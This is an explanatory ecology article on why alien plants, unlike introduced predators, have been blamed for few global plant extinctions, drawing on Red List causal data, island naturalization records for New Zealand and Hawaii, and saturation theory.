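# Why invasive plants and other competitors have caused few recorded extinctions

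## What is a plant invasion, and what would count as an extinction caused by one?

A plant invasion is the spread of a plant through a region that it reached only with human help, to the point where it harms the species already living there. Ecologists call a species native to a region if it arrived without people, and alien if people carried it in, whether on purpose, as with crops and garden flowers, or by accident, as with weed seeds in cargo. Most aliens never spread far from where people introduced them. A few take over whole hillsides, and botanists have warned for decades that those few could drive native plants to extinction. Very few such extinctions are on record. How reassuring that is depends partly on the meanings of "invasive", "extinct" and "caused", which writers on the subject have not always used in the same way.

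### From garden plant to invader

*Miconia calvescens* is a small tree from the rainforests of Central and South America, with purple-backed leaves up to a metre long. In 1937 a botanical garden on Tahiti, in French Polynesia, planted it as an ornamental. *Tahiti's native flora endangered by the invasion of Miconia calvescens* (Meyer and Florence, 1996) describes its spread. The tree drew little attention until the early 1970s, when botanists noticed it forming pure stands on a plateau where it had been planted some time after 1937. The territory's government did not declare it a noxious species until 1990. By the mid-1990s the tree covered more than two-thirds of the island, over 70,000 hectares, from near sea level up into the cloud forest at 1,300 metres.

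*Naturalization and invasion of alien plants* (Richardson, Pyšek and colleagues, 2000) provides the standard vocabulary for such a history, dividing it into stages that each begin when the plant gets past a barrier. Introduction means that people have moved the plant or its seeds across a major geographical barrier, in miconia's case several thousand kilometres of ocean. Many introduced plants then remain "casual", which means they may flower and even reproduce occasionally but die out unless people keep bringing more. A plant has naturalized once it reproduces regularly and sustains its population over many life cycles without help. It becomes invasive when its offspring appear well away from the parents. The suggested rough scale is more than 100 metres in under 50 years for plants that spread by seed, and more than 6 metres in three years for plants that creep by roots or stems.

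Miconia must have naturalized during the decades when nobody was watching it. Its seedlings tolerate deep shade, a lone tree can fertilize itself and so found a new population, and introduced birds such as the red-vented bulbul eat its berries and spread the seeds. Few species have so many advantages. More than 1,500 alien plants grow in the Society Islands, which include Tahiti, but Meyer and Florence list just twenty as Tahiti's main invaders.

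*A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) extended the scheme to animals and added captivity or cultivation as a barrier, which plant ecologists had tended to skip. Most house plants, for example, have been carried across an ocean but have not escaped cultivation. A species can fail at any barrier, and some fail even after spreading, when a booming population collapses.

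Neither scheme makes harm part of the definition. Richardson and colleagues wanted "invasive" to describe only spread. They estimated that 50 to 80 percent of invaders have harmful effects, and that about a tenth of invasive plants change the character of ecosystems over large areas. By contrast, the Convention on Biological Diversity and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a membership body of governments and civil society groups, reserve the word for alien species that do damage, as *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (2020) explains. The spread-based definition also has a weakness. *The spread of non-native species* (2025) points out that ecologists have no widely accepted threshold for what counts as spread. Because damage is what matters for extinction, "invasive species" from here on means a naturalized species that spreads widely and does harm. Miconia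 qualifies under any definition, but the number of plants counted as invasive can vary greatly with the definition used.

### Competitors, consumers and diseases

Plants need light, water, nutrients and somewhere to root. An alien plant competes with its neighbours by taking these things first or blocking access to them. Miconia competes mainly by shade, and native seedlings cannot survive under its closed canopy. Meyer and Florence cite an earlier survey in which the number of native species fell as the infestation grew heavier. When a competitor completely removes another species from a place, ecologists call it competitive exclusion.

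Alien plants can also do harm without competing directly for resources. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* (Downey and Richardson, 2016) lists several ways this happens. Some species release chemicals that suppress their neighbours. Others interfere with the partnerships that natives depend on, change how often an area burns, or transform the habitat.

Predation, grazing and disease differ from competition because the attacker feeds on the victim or infects it. French Polynesia, where miconia also grows, has examples of all three. On Moorea, several species of native land snail went extinct after people introduced the rosy wolfsnail, a carnivorous snail. In the Marquesas, feral goats grazed the native vegetation so heavily that alien grasses replaced it. On Raiatea, a fungus and rats now appear to be the main killers of *Apetahia raiateensis*, a shrub that grows nowhere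 else, according to *Préservation de la flore endémique polynésienne* (French Polynesia's environment directorate, 2018).

A report may list all of these attackers as "alien species". If goats eat a native plant to extinction, an alien species caused the loss, but the goats were not the plant's competitors, so the loss is not evidence that alien *plants* can drive native ones to extinction. The cause is harder to identify in the Marquesas, where goats cleared the land and alien grasses now cover it. The grasses may well keep native seedlings from coming back, and someone who looked only at the present vegetation could easily blame the grasses for the whole loss.

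Competitors may also harm plants more slowly than plant-eating animals do. A rat or a goat can kill a plant outright, while a competitor often leaves the adults alive but stops young plants from replacing them, and an adult tree can take a very long time to die.

### Decline, local loss and extinction

Between a healthy species and an extinct one lie several conditions that writers often run together. Downey and Richardson set them out as a series of thresholds:

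| Threshold | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1. Decline | Deaths outrun births and arrivals, so the population shrinks |
| 2. Loss of living plants from a population | Only dormant seeds or buried plant parts remain there |
| 3. Local extinction | The seeds there have gone too, but the species survives elsewhere |
| 4. Loss of living plants from every population | Only seeds in the soil remain |
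| 5. Extinction in the wild | Nothing remains in nature; plants in cultivation or seeds in storage may survive |
| 6. Global extinction | The last individual anywhere has died, including the last living seed |

Plants are hard to classify as extinct because the soil can contain living, dormant seeds, called the seed bank. A species with no visible plants left on a hillside may still grow back from these seeds.

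Real cases fall all along this scale. After 26 years of invasion by the vine *Clematis vitalba* at a site in New Zealand, surveyors could not find 24 percent of the native plant species previously recorded there. The survey could show only that those species had disappeared above ground at that site. The last known wild tree of *Ochrosia brownii*, from the Marquesan island of Nuku Hiva, died in 2013, while one plant survived in cultivation. The species is therefore extinct in the wild, unless seeds or overlooked trees remain. Botanists also sometimes find missing plants again. They presumed a Society Islands form of the shrub *Sesbania coccinea* extinct in 2010 and found a population on the atoll of Tupai two years later. In 2017, in remote wet forest full of miconia, they rediscovered *Atractocarpus tahitensis*, which grows only on Tahiti.

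Writers can easily mistake threatened species for extinct ones. Meyer and Florence estimated that miconia directly threatened 40 to 50 of the plant species that grow only on Tahiti, and thought these were on the verge of extinction. Their table of the plants most at risk marks only one species as possibly extinct ("EX?"). Two decades later Nature World News, in *Invasive ornamental plant spreads outside botanical gardens invading tropical forests* (2015), reported that between 40 and 50 of Tahiti's native plants "have disappeared". No such wave of extinctions had taken place. *Metabarcoding and Metabolomics Reveal the Effect of the Invasive Alien Tree Miconia* (2023) still describes several dozen endemic plants (species confined to one area) as threatened by the tree.

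### How the Red List assigns causes

Most global counts of extinctions are based on the IUCN Red List of Threatened Species, a catalogue that covered more than 175,000 animals, plants and fungi by mid-2026. Assessors use five sets of numerical criteria to place each species in a category, from Least Concern and Near Threatened through three grades of threat (Vulnerable, Endangered, Critically Endangered) to Extinct in the Wild and Extinct. Species with too little information are listed as Data Deficient. As Downey and Richardson restate the definition, a species counts as extinct when exhaustive surveys have found no individual. The surveys must cover the places in its native range where it could be expected to grow, over a period that suits its life cycle.

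Assessors also record what threatened the species, using a standard scheme of twelve broad classes such as agriculture, pollution and "biological resource use", which includes hunting and harvesting. Alien species fall under code 8.1, "Invasive non-native/alien species/diseases", which is subdivided only by whether the assessor names the alien species. Cats, goats, fungi and shade trees all share this code, so a total for 8.1 combines competition with predation, grazing and disease.

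Smith (2020), in *The IUCN Red List and invasive alien species*, added up these codes for groups in which IUCN had assessed every species, using the 2016 edition of the list. Alien species were a driver in 165 of 291 extinctions (including extinctions in the wild), or 56.7 percent, more than any other threat. They were the only listed threat in 16 percent. The first figure is higher because it also includes extinctions with several listed threats. An alien species is the sole cause of a loss if it was enough by itself, and a contributing cause if it acted alongside hunting, farming or something else. A tally of contributing causes counts a species once under every threat listed for it, whether that threat killed nine-tenths of the population or only the last few individuals.

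The causes of an extinction can be hard to separate. Goats, cattle and invasive plants have all degraded the habitat of *Apostates rapae*, a shrub on the island of Rapa that botanists rediscovered on sea cliffs in 2002. If the shrub died out, an assessor could fairly list the invasive plants as a cause, but not as the only one.

Smith's percentages are also weak evidence about plants, because the only plants in the groups they cover are conifers and cycads. Across the whole Red List, the alien species most often named as causes of extinction are animals that eat other species. Rats are named in 95 extinctions, cats in 73, the rosy wolfsnail in 43, goats in 25 and pigs in 22. Plants make up 346 of the 791 alien species that assessors have named as threats, but only one plant, the cinnamon tree *Cinnamomum verum*, is listed for more than five extinctions, with six. This contrast suggests that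 alien plants cause fewer extinctions than alien animals that eat other species, though it may partly reflect the fact that people watch birds and mammals much more closely than herbs and shrubs.

Red List entries for plants threatened by other plants are often vague. Downey and Richardson examined the 482 plant species for which the list gave alien plants as a threat in August 2015. For 59 percent of them, it named no particular invader, only "weeds" or something similar. Even when the invaders are named, it is hard to tell which one is responsible. Of the threatened native plants in New South Wales that were at risk from invasive plants, 43 percent faced more than one invader, and at least one faced more than ten.

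Downey and Richardson set four conditions for showing that an invasive plant caused an extinction. The invader must harm the native through an identifiable process, and the harm must exceed what the native can tolerate. The harm must also last long enough, given how long the native and its seeds live, and cover the native's entire range. The last condition is very hard to meet, because a native with a single healthy stand beyond the invader's reach can lose every other population and still not be extinct. One invader is therefore unlikely to eliminate a widespread species, at least in the short term. The natives for which all four conditions could be met are mostly those with tiny ranges, such as a shrub confined to a few wet ridges on Tahiti. To call the invader the sole cause, one would also have to rule out goats, rats and farming.

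### Many arrivals, few recorded losses

*The global geography of plant invasion risk* (Omer, Dullinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 16,429 species of vascular plants (ferns, conifers and flowering plants, but not mosses) have naturalized outside their native range. About 6 percent of them, or roughly a thousand species, do enough damage to count as invasive. New arrivals continue, with no sign of levelling off. Many islands have gained far more alien plant species than they have lost native ones. Yet Downey and Richardson knew of no native plant whose global extinction was entirely or directly caused by alien plants, whereas introduced predators have clearly wiped out many animals. They quote ecologists who called the small number of plant losses "somewhat of a mystery".

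There are three possible explanations. Native plants may persist, in reduced numbers or in spots where the invader grows poorly. Their extinctions may instead be delayed, because old trees and buried seeds can outlast the conditions their species needs, which ecologists call extinction debt. Or some plants may already be extinct without anyone having recorded the loss or its cause. The Red List does lag behind events. The Hawaiian plant *Delissea sinuata* entered it in 2025 as Extinct at its first assessment, as The Namibian reported in *Nearly 50 000 species now face extinction*. Different explanations could hold for different plants on the same island.

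## Have island floras gained species, and are they full?

Many islands now have more plant species than they had before people settled them, because many species have arrived and few native ones are recorded as lost. *Species invasions exceed extinctions on islands worldwide* (Sax, Gaines and Brown 2002) documented this pattern, which is a main reason many ecologists doubt that alien plants often drive native ones to extinction. If competition often caused extinctions, islands with hundreds or thousands of introduced species should have lost many native ones. One objection is that there may be a limit to how many plant species an island can hold, and that extinctions begin only once it is full.

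### Gains and losses since people arrived

Sax, Gaines and Brown chose remote islands, including New Zealand, Hawaii and Lord Howe Island in the Tasman Sea, because naturalists there have kept fairly full records of which species arrived and which disappeared. Few places on the continents have such records. For each island, they compared the number of alien species that had naturalized with the number of native species that had died out there, treating vascular plants and land birds separately. They did not count garden plants without wild populations.

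New Zealand had lost about 3 of some 2,000 native plant species and gained 2,069 naturalized ones. It had also lost 38 of its 91 native land bird species. Across the islands as a whole, the number of plant species had roughly doubled. The number of land bird species had hardly changed, because about as many species had naturalized as had been lost.

New Zealand has lost a share of its bird species nearly 300 times larger than the share of its plant species. Introduced predators and human hunters killed many of those birds, so the contrast fits the idea that being eaten is more dangerous than competition. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the plants also faced new animals that ate them. Brandt, Bellingham and colleagues (2020), in *Naturalised plants transform the composition and function of the New Zealand flora*, point out that the country had no browsing or grazing mammals before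 Europeans brought them. Forest covered about 90 percent of the land when Māori arrived around 1280, and settlers then burned and cleared much of it. Three plant extinctions is a very small number given all these changes, which is reassuring if the count is right, but it may be too low.

The clearances also help explain where alien plants found room to grow. Before people arrived, New Zealand's open ground was mainly above the treeline and in other places where trees could not take over. Alien plants now dominate more than half of the country's land area, much of it pasture, plantation and town. Brandt and colleagues show that these plants also differ from the natives. They include 67 families and 649 genera with no native members, and 74.0 percent of them are herbs, compared with 65.6 percent of the natives. A country can double its list of plants in this way without most of the natives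 growing beside most of the aliens. Miconia is so dangerous on Tahiti partly because it does invade closed native forest.

Native plants in Hawaii survive mainly on the cooler upper slopes, where they may yet meet more naturalized competitors. Brock and Daehler (2021), in *Plant naturalization trends reflect socioeconomic history*, looked up the native climates of Hawaii's naturalized plants. Almost half could grow equally well at middle and upper elevations, although most people think of these plants as weeds of the tropical lowlands. The number of extinctions so far is therefore low partly because some of the competition has not yet happened.

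### The idea of a limit

In *Species invasions and extinction*, Sax and Gaines (2008) asked whether there is a limit to how many plant species an island can hold. The number of native species on an island accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the number of naturalized species. The match was close to one for one, so an island with 500 native plants tended to have about 500 naturalized ones. Perhaps every island has room for about twice its native flora, and the islands had just reached that limit.

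The idea that an island has a characteristic number of species goes back to the equilibrium theory of island biogeography, which the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson proposed in 1963. In this theory, new species keep reaching an island while resident species keep dying out. As the island fills, colonization slows because more of the arrivals belong to species already there. Extinction speeds up because there are more species to lose and each has a smaller population. When the two rates are equal, the number of species stops changing, although individual species still come and go. This balance occurs at a lower number of species on remote islands, which fewer colonists reach, and at a higher number on large islands, where populations are bigger and die out less often.

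Ships and aircraft have enormously raised the rate at which species colonize islands. In theory, the number of species should then rise until extinctions match arrivals again. In a July 2026 review, *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity in the Anthropocene*, Matthews, Sayol and colleagues note that people both introduce species and raise the extinction rate by hunting and altering habitats. No one knows where the new balance lies, or whether there is one.

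People have even reversed the usual effect of distance, which is to reduce the number of species on an island. Bach, Kreft and colleagues (2022), in *Phylogenetic composition of native island floras influences naturalized alien species richness*, modelled the seed plants of 249 islands and found more naturalized species on the remoter ones, after allowing for area, climate, wealth, airports and other factors. One possible reason is that a remote flora descends from a few chance colonists. Whole plant families never arrived, so newcomers may find it easier to take the light, water and soil those families would have used. Islands whose native plants were closely related did have more naturalized species, as this explanation predicts, but the effect was small, and remoter islands still had more naturalized species after the model allowed for relatedness.

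The one-for-one match is weaker evidence of a limit than it looks. Large islands with varied terrain suit many species, native or alien, so the two counts will rise together whether or not either is near a limit. Omer and colleagues mapped where 9,701 naturalized plants could live, using a model based only on climate, land use and soil acidity, with no limit on the number of species. They found that places rich in native plants also suited more of the naturalized ones.

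The numbers of naturalized and native species also don't match in a broader sample. On the 249 islands that Bach and colleagues studied, many of them close to continents, naturalized species made up from 4 percent of the flora (Urup, in the Kuril Islands) to 89 percent (Ascension, in the South Atlantic), or about eight naturalized species for every native one on Ascension. If islands have a limit on the number of plant species, it is not twice the native number on all of them.

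Bach and colleagues did find a possible sign of crowding. Islands with more native species had more naturalized species, but the naturalized species made up a smaller share of the flora. The team concluded that a flora richer in native species resists newcomers. The evidence for this is weak, because their models explained only 4 or 5 percent of the variation in the share, compared with 57 percent of the variation in the number of naturalized species. They also concede that the same pattern could arise if people carry much the same limited set of plants to islands everywhere.

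### Three ways an island could respond to more arrivals

Sax and Gaines set out three scenarios. Imagine an island that started with 500 native plants and has gained 500 naturalized ones.

If there is no saturation, the 1,000 species leave some space or resources unused, or divide them so that another species can still establish itself. People bring more plants, some naturalize, and the total rises to 1,100 and then 1,200. The new plants do not wipe out natives, though goats or bulldozers still may.

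Under blocked colonization, the plants already present occupy nearly every site and take up nearly all the light, water and nutrients. Seeds of a new species arrive and may germinate, but the seedlings die. Introductions continue, but new species stop naturalizing, so the total number of species stays at about 1,000. This benefits the natives, because the newcomers that might have displaced them never establish.

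In the bad case, saturation by extinction, new species can still establish, but the island eventually loses one species for each new one. After 200 more naturalizations, the total is still 1,000 because 200 of the earlier species have died out. Some of these would be aliens from previous decades and others would be natives, including species that grow nowhere else. If the extinctions happen slowly, the total first climbs to 1,200 and later falls back. In the meantime, the island carries an extinction debt of 200 species, though a botanist counting species would see only the increase.

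### Why the historical records could not decide

To choose between these scenarios, Sax and Gaines used species lists that botanists had compiled at different dates to calculate how the average ratio of naturalized to native plants across islands had changed. The ratio rose steadily from 0.07 in 1860 to 1.07 in 2000. On many individual islands, the number of naturalized plants also rose in a roughly straight line. If an island were running out of room, the increase should slow. The islands therefore seem to have been still gaining naturalized plants when they reached the one-for-one ratio of 2000, rather than to have settled at that level.

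A steady rise in the number of naturalized species is still compatible with blocked colonization, because nobody knew how many species people had brought to the islands. Suppose 100 new plant species reach an island in one decade and 10 naturalize, then 200 arrive in the next decade and again 10 naturalize. The count rises by 10 each decade even though a new species' chance of success has halved. Botanists record the introduced plants that naturalize, but they have rarely recorded the ones that fail.

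The number of naturalized alien plants in Hawaii grew at a roughly constant rate from 1910 to 2010, with no sign of a plateau. Brock and Daehler found this by dating naturalizations from almost 78,000 herbarium specimens and published reports, then comparing a straight line, an accelerating curve and a levelling-off curve. Within the total, naturalizations of ornamental plants increased exponentially while those of agricultural plants declined, as Hawaii moved from farming to tourism. A plateau alone would not have shown that the islands were full, because naturalizations can also slow when border inspectors get stricter or when traders have already shipped most of the plants that could live there.

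Saturation by extinction, in which each new arrival eventually causes another species to die out, is even harder to rule out. If displaced plants take centuries to disappear, an island with more species than it can sustain looks the same as one with room for more. Lord Howe Island provides a little evidence against this kind of saturation, because only 4 of its 183 naturalized plants (2 percent) had later disappeared. If each arrival eliminated a species, more of the earlier aliens should have been lost. But the older aliens could be dying out slowly, as the natives might be, so the low loss rate is evidence only against rapid turnover.

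### Three naturalized species for every two natives?

Sax and Gaines also projected their trend forward. The average ratio had risen by 1.00 in 140 years, or about 0.007 a year. Another sixty years at that pace would add 0.43, bringing the ratio to 1.50 in 2060, or three naturalized plants for every two natives. The projected ratio for 2020 is 1.21, so more recent counts can give some idea of whether the trend is holding.

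The projection depends on the accuracy of the old surveys. If the botanists of 1860 skipped common weeds while carefully collecting natives, the true starting ratio was higher than 0.07, the rise since then was slower, and the figure for 2060 is somewhat too high. A shortage of new plants is less likely to undermine the projection, at least in New Zealand. Europeans brought in more than 25,000 species, according to Brandt and colleagues, and only about a tenth of the introduced plants have naturalized.

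Hawaii at first appears to fit the line almost perfectly. Brock and Daehler counted 1,488 naturalized species on the six main islands they studied. These make up at least 55 percent of the archipelago's flora, or at least 1.22 for each native species. In New Zealand, by contrast, the naturalized share seems to have fallen. In December 2005, Beston reported in the *New Zealand Herald* article *Native plants outnumbered* that natives were officially in the minority for the first time, with 2,400 naturalized plants and about 2,350 natives in herbarium records. By 2020, Brandt and colleagues' count of naturalized plants was down to 1,798, or 43.9 percent of the flora.

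| Count | Naturalized | Native | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, published 2002 | 2,069 | about 2,000 | about 1.0 |
| New Zealand, 2005, herbarium records | 2,400 | about 2,350 | 1.02 |
| New Zealand, 2020, self-sustaining species only | 1,798 | about 2,300 | 0.78 |
| Hawaii, published 2021, without doubtful cases | 1,488 | about 1,220 at most | at least 1.22 |
| Hawaii, published 2021, with 225 doubtful cases | 1,713 | about 1,220 at most | about 1.4 |
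| Average island on the 2008 trend line, in 2020 | – | – | 1.21 |

New Zealand's count of alien plants fell by 600 in fifteen years because Brandt and colleagues left out casual plants, cultivated varieties and certain hybrids. In Hawaii, Brock and Daehler excluded 225 plants whose naturalization was in doubt, and adding them would raise the ratio to about 1.4. Such choices change the ratio by around 0.2, as much as the 2008 trend line rises in 25 years or more. Comparing counts made under different rules is therefore a poor test of the projection, and Hawaii's apparent agreement with it may be luck.

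The obvious source for a wider test is the Global Naturalized Alien Flora (GloNAF), a database of naturalized plants in regions around the world. *The Global Naturalized Alien Flora (GloNAF) database* (2019) describes a version with 13,939 kinds of plant from 1,029 regions, 381 of them islands. *The updated Global Naturalized Alien Flora (GloNAF 2.0) database* (2025), by Davis, Dawson and colleagues, describes an update that raised the total to 16,429, the figure Omer and colleagues cite. Davis and colleagues call this a 26 percent increase, though the published totals differ by only 18 percent. They had also switched to a new standard list of plant names and removed outdated records, which probably shrank the old total before they added to it.

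Most of this growth is weak evidence of how fast islands are filling. The number of regions rose by 31 percent. A later release by Dawson, van Kleunen and colleagues covers 427 islands and draws on 336 sources, up from 210 in the 2019 version. Many of the additional plants may have been growing wild for decades in places that the database did not yet cover. GloNAF also omits native plants, so anyone who wants a ratio of naturalized to native plants has to combine it with another database. When Bach and colleagues did so, one database's count of naturalized plants was at least 1.6 times the other's for 27 islands. The team went through the lists by hand and chose the higher count for every island but one.

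A proper test would require recounting the islands in the 2008 average under the original rules. Until someone does that, the recent figures support only the weaker conclusion that naturalized plants were still accumulating in Hawaii up to 2010, and that New Zealand has thousands of introduced species that could still go wild. Brock and Daehler cite a 2019 survey by Essl and colleagues, which found that naturalized plants outnumber natives on 82 other islands and archipelagos, about a quarter of the total. Native species are still the majority on most islands.

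Individual islands can also keep gaining plant species after new ones stop reaching the archipelago. In Hawaii, the average naturalized plant spreads to 1.86 more islands per decade and eventually reaches most of the major islands. Many recent arrivals have reached only one or two islands so far, and they could still spread to the rest even if all imports were banned.

### How well does anyone know the original floras?

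These comparisons need a starting point, which is uncertain for most islands. Matthews and colleagues accept that many islands now have more species than before human settlement. They report more than 1,400 naturalized plant species in Hawaii, roughly as many as its original flora had. But they warn that people began to change island floras soon after landing, in some places thousands of years before any botanist arrived. This makes it hard to tell natural patterns from those people made, a gap in knowledge that ecologists call the Hookerian shortfall, after the nineteenth-century botanist Joseph Dalton Hooker.

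Birds are probably the best-studied island animals, and their bones survive in caves and dunes. Even so, researchers estimate that people caused more than 750 unrecorded extinctions of island birds, on top of roughly 500 known ones. Plants leave a much poorer record, and Matthews and colleagues think many plant extinctions have probably gone unrecorded.

Unrecorded extinctions cast much more doubt on the 2002 finding that hardly any native plants died out than on the finding that island floras gained species. To cancel New Zealand's gain, some 2,000 native plant species would have to have vanished unnoticed, which is very hard to believe. Sax, Gaines and Brown checked whether undocumented extinctions could change their result, and still found an overall increase. But if New Zealand's botanists missed as large a share of extinctions as ornithologists seem to have missed among island birds,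 the country has lost 7 or 8 native plants rather than the recorded 3. If they missed 97, the true loss is 100 species, about 5 percent of the native flora, and the country's total has still nearly doubled.

If early settlers wiped out several hundred Hawaiian plant species before anyone recorded them, the original flora was larger than botanists think. Some later arrivals would then have filled space left by lost species, and Hawaii's present richness would be weaker evidence that an island can hold twice as many plant species as it once did.

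## Which extinctions have been blamed on invasive plants?

Ecologists have blamed invasive plants for many declines and local losses of native plants, but for hardly any global extinctions. In 2016 Downey and Richardson found no native plant whose extinction could be attributed entirely or directly to alien plants. A count published in February 2026 may include a few such extinctions, but it does not name the species. People also cite much larger figures, such as the claim that alien species helped cause a quarter of all plant extinctions. Most of these figures either group invasive plants with goats, rats and diseases or describe species that are still alive.

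### A quarter of plant extinctions

*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that assessors for the 2017 Red List named an alien species as a cause for 39 of 153 extinct plants, or 25 percent. They named alien species more often than any other cause, but only slightly more often than harvesting (36 extinctions) or farming (30).

This total also includes grazing animals and diseases, so assessors blamed an invasive plant in at most 39 cases. Animals probably account for many of the 39. Peh and Bird (2026), in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*, linked invasive mammals to a significant proportion of extinctions among plants, as well as among birds, reptiles and other mammals.

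Claims about alien species are easily misread as claims about alien plants. Manzo, Epifanio and colleagues (2025), in *Interspecific competition with the American Xanthium orientale L. as a possible cause*, cite the same count for the statement that "alien plant species" contributed to about 25 percent of plant extinctions. The count shows only that some alien organism contributed to each of these extinctions, and the total doesn't rule out that most of those organisms were animals, such as goats.

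In their 2008 study of islands, Sax and Gaines tried to isolate the role of competition in extinctions. Among 204 vertebrate extinctions on the Red List, competition was a contributing cause in 18, or 9 percent, and the sole cause in none. They did not count plant extinctions the same way because they judged the listed causes too speculative to analyse.

The vertebrate result is good evidence that competition rarely drives vertebrates extinct, but it is weaker evidence about plants. Introduced cats and snakes can eat native animals, so predation was likely to dominate the vertebrate figures. Apart from a few parasites, introduced plants harm other plants mainly by competing with them or changing their habitat. If introduced plants do cause plant extinctions, competition should make up much more than 9 percent of the causes.

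### Extinctions with an alien as the sole cause

Peh and Bird looked for extinctions that invasive alien species had caused without hunting, farming or logging also playing a part. They began with the 981 animals and plants that the Red List classed as extinct or extinct in the wild in October 2023. Assessors had linked 338 of these losses to an invasive alien species. Peh and Bird read each record and kept the species for which an alien was the only cause, dropping any where the assessor described the alien's role as uncertain or merely possible. That left 84 extinctions, about 9 percent of the 981.

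More than half of the 84 extinct species were molluscs, largely because of the rosy wolfsnail. Molluscs were also the most common invaders, at 52 percent, followed by mammals at 23 percent and plants at 9 percent, so assessors blamed about seven or eight of the extinctions on an invasive plant alone.

This does not necessarily contradict Downey and Richardson, who had found no such extinctions among native plants, because the seven or eight victims may all have been animals. Peh and Bird group the victims by class and do not name the species that invasive plants eliminated. An alien tree that takes over a forest can remove the food or shelter of an insect or a snail that lives nowhere else, and 83 percent of the 84 extinct species lived in habitats dominated by trees. Peh and Bird do not present these cases as plants driving out plants, and they write that invasive plants are rarely the primary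 cause of an extinction.

Checking seven or eight Red List accounts could settle whether any of the victims was a plant. If one was, the 2016 finding will need an exception, at least formally. The basis for the assessor's judgement would then matter, because an assessor can name a cause after weighing whatever is known about a species, which may be very little. Downey and Richardson ask for more, including evidence that the invader did enough harm for long enough across the native species' whole range.

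Counts of extinctions with a sole cause are also unreliable. The 2017 list gave an alien species as the only driver of 126 extinctions. Six years later, Peh and Bird worked from a longer list but accepted only 84, probably because they read the accounts and excluded the doubtful ones. Accounts can also miss a cause. A botanist who finds a dead shrub under a thicket of alien trees may record the trees as the cause and never learn that rats had been eating the shrub's seeds for a century.

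### The IPBES figures

The most widely quoted totals come from the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which reviews evidence on nature for governments. Its *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) reports that invasive alien species contributed to 60 percent of recorded global extinctions and were the only driver of 16 percent. These figures are close to the 57 and 16 percent that Smith found in fully assessed groups, but far above the 34 and 9 percent calculated from Peh and Bird's figures.

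Much of the gap probably comes from extinctions with no listed cause, which made up 461 of the 935 on the 2017 Red List. Alien species were a cause of 300 extinctions, which is 32 percent of all 935 but 63 percent of the 474 with a listed cause. The higher percentage is a fair estimate for all extinctions only if the unexplained ones had much the same causes as the others. Both percentages cover all alien species, not only plants.

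Roy and colleagues also report that at least 218 invasive species have caused 1,215 documented local extinctions of native species. In protected areas alone, 53 invasive species caused 240 local extinctions. Local extinctions make up 9 percent of the documented impacts of invasive species on islands and 4 percent of those on mainlands. The totals again combine all kinds of invasive and native species, and Roy and colleagues rate the evidence for them "established but incomplete", meaning that the studies generally agree but are few.

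These numbers still show that invaders often remove native species from particular places. Most such losses can in principle be reversed, since the species can return from somewhere else. The plants missing from the New Zealand site invaded by *Clematis vitalba* included populations of at least four threatened species, as Downey and Richardson note, but none of these losses was a global extinction.

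The assessment attributes 27 percent of the harm to native species to changes in the ecosystem, such as changes to soil or water, 24 percent to competition, 18 percent to predation and 12 percent to grazing and other plant-eating. Researchers therefore report harm from competition more often than harm from predation. Yet the invaders that stand out in the record of global extinctions are predators, such as the rosy wolfsnail and the brown tree snake, which wiped out the Guam flycatcher. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* also concludes, from observational comparisons, that alien predators are far more likely than alien competitors to cause extinctions. Competition seems to harm native species often but rarely eliminate them, or else to eliminate them slowly.

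### "Threatened by" does not mean "driven extinct by"

Prosser and Brain (2024), in *Where have all the flowers gone?*, used official recovery plans to rank the causes of decline for each plant species that the United States and Canada had listed as at risk. Non-native species were the primary cause for 407 of 938 plants in the United States (43 percent), ahead of habitat alteration (240) and development (217). In Canada they ranked third, as the primary cause for 40 of 206 plants (19 percent).

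The American figure covers insect pests and introduced plant-eaters as well as invasive plants, so it does not show that invasive plants are driving hundreds of species to extinction. Nearly half of the listed American plants, 458, are in the Pacific region of the US Fish and Wildlife Service, and most of those grow in Hawaii or Guam. Europeans released pigs and goats in Hawaii, and later cattle, sheep and deer. Prosser and Brain describe the effect of these animals on Hawaii's endemic plants as profoundly negative. Many of the 407 are therefore probably threatened at least partly by introduced animals that eat or trample them.

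The rankings are rough. Some recovery plans do not rank the threats, so Prosser and Brain used their own judgement, and the listings go back as far as 1977. Brain also works for Syngenta, a pesticide manufacturer, and the study concludes that pesticides are rarely a main cause of decline. That is a reason to treat the ranking with care, though the underlying plans are government documents that anyone can check.

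Even a perfect ranking of threats would only forecast which species might die out. Officials put species on these lists because they think they could die out, and a listing is meant to prompt work to prevent it. If rangers clear an alien shrub from around the last stand of a native herb and the herb survives, the shrub was a real threat but caused no extinction. Such work has probably prevented some of the extinctions that invasive plants would have caused, although nobody knows how many.

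The global Red List shows how loosely the word "threat" can apply. Downey and Richardson's tally of the 482 plants for which it named alien plants as a threat in August 2015 also recorded each species' category and population trend:

| Red List category | Declining | Stable or increasing | Trend unknown or not given | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critically Endangered | 64 | 13 | 83 | 160 |
| Endangered | 58 | 8 | 39 | 105 |
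| Vulnerable | 31 | 13 | 36 | 80 |
| Near Threatened | 20 | 5 | 18 | 43 |
| Least Concern | 10 | 38 | 46 | 94 |
| All | 183 | 77 | 222 | 482 |

Of these 482 plants, 94, almost a fifth, were in the lowest category of risk. Assessors had recorded a decline in only 183, or 38 percent, and for 222 they gave no trend or listed it as unknown. Sixty-four of the declining plants were Critically Endangered, and some may since have died out. Even for these, the entry shows only that an assessor considered alien plants a threat, not that alien plants caused the decline.

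Downey and Richardson complain that people have mistaken threat assessments for measurements of impact. They worry that readers who take a list of 482 threatened plants as a list of extinctions, and then find no extinctions, may decide that botanists invented the problem.

### The cocklebur that disappeared from Italy

*Xanthium strumarium*, an annual cocklebur native to Europe and other parts of the Old World, is one of the few candidates for which researchers have tested competition by experiment. A close American relative, *Xanthium orientale*, had naturalized near Pavia in northern Italy by the 1820s and now grows in every Italian region. As botanists collected more of the American species, the native species almost vanished from their collections. The last known Italian specimen of the native species was collected in Sicily in 1973.

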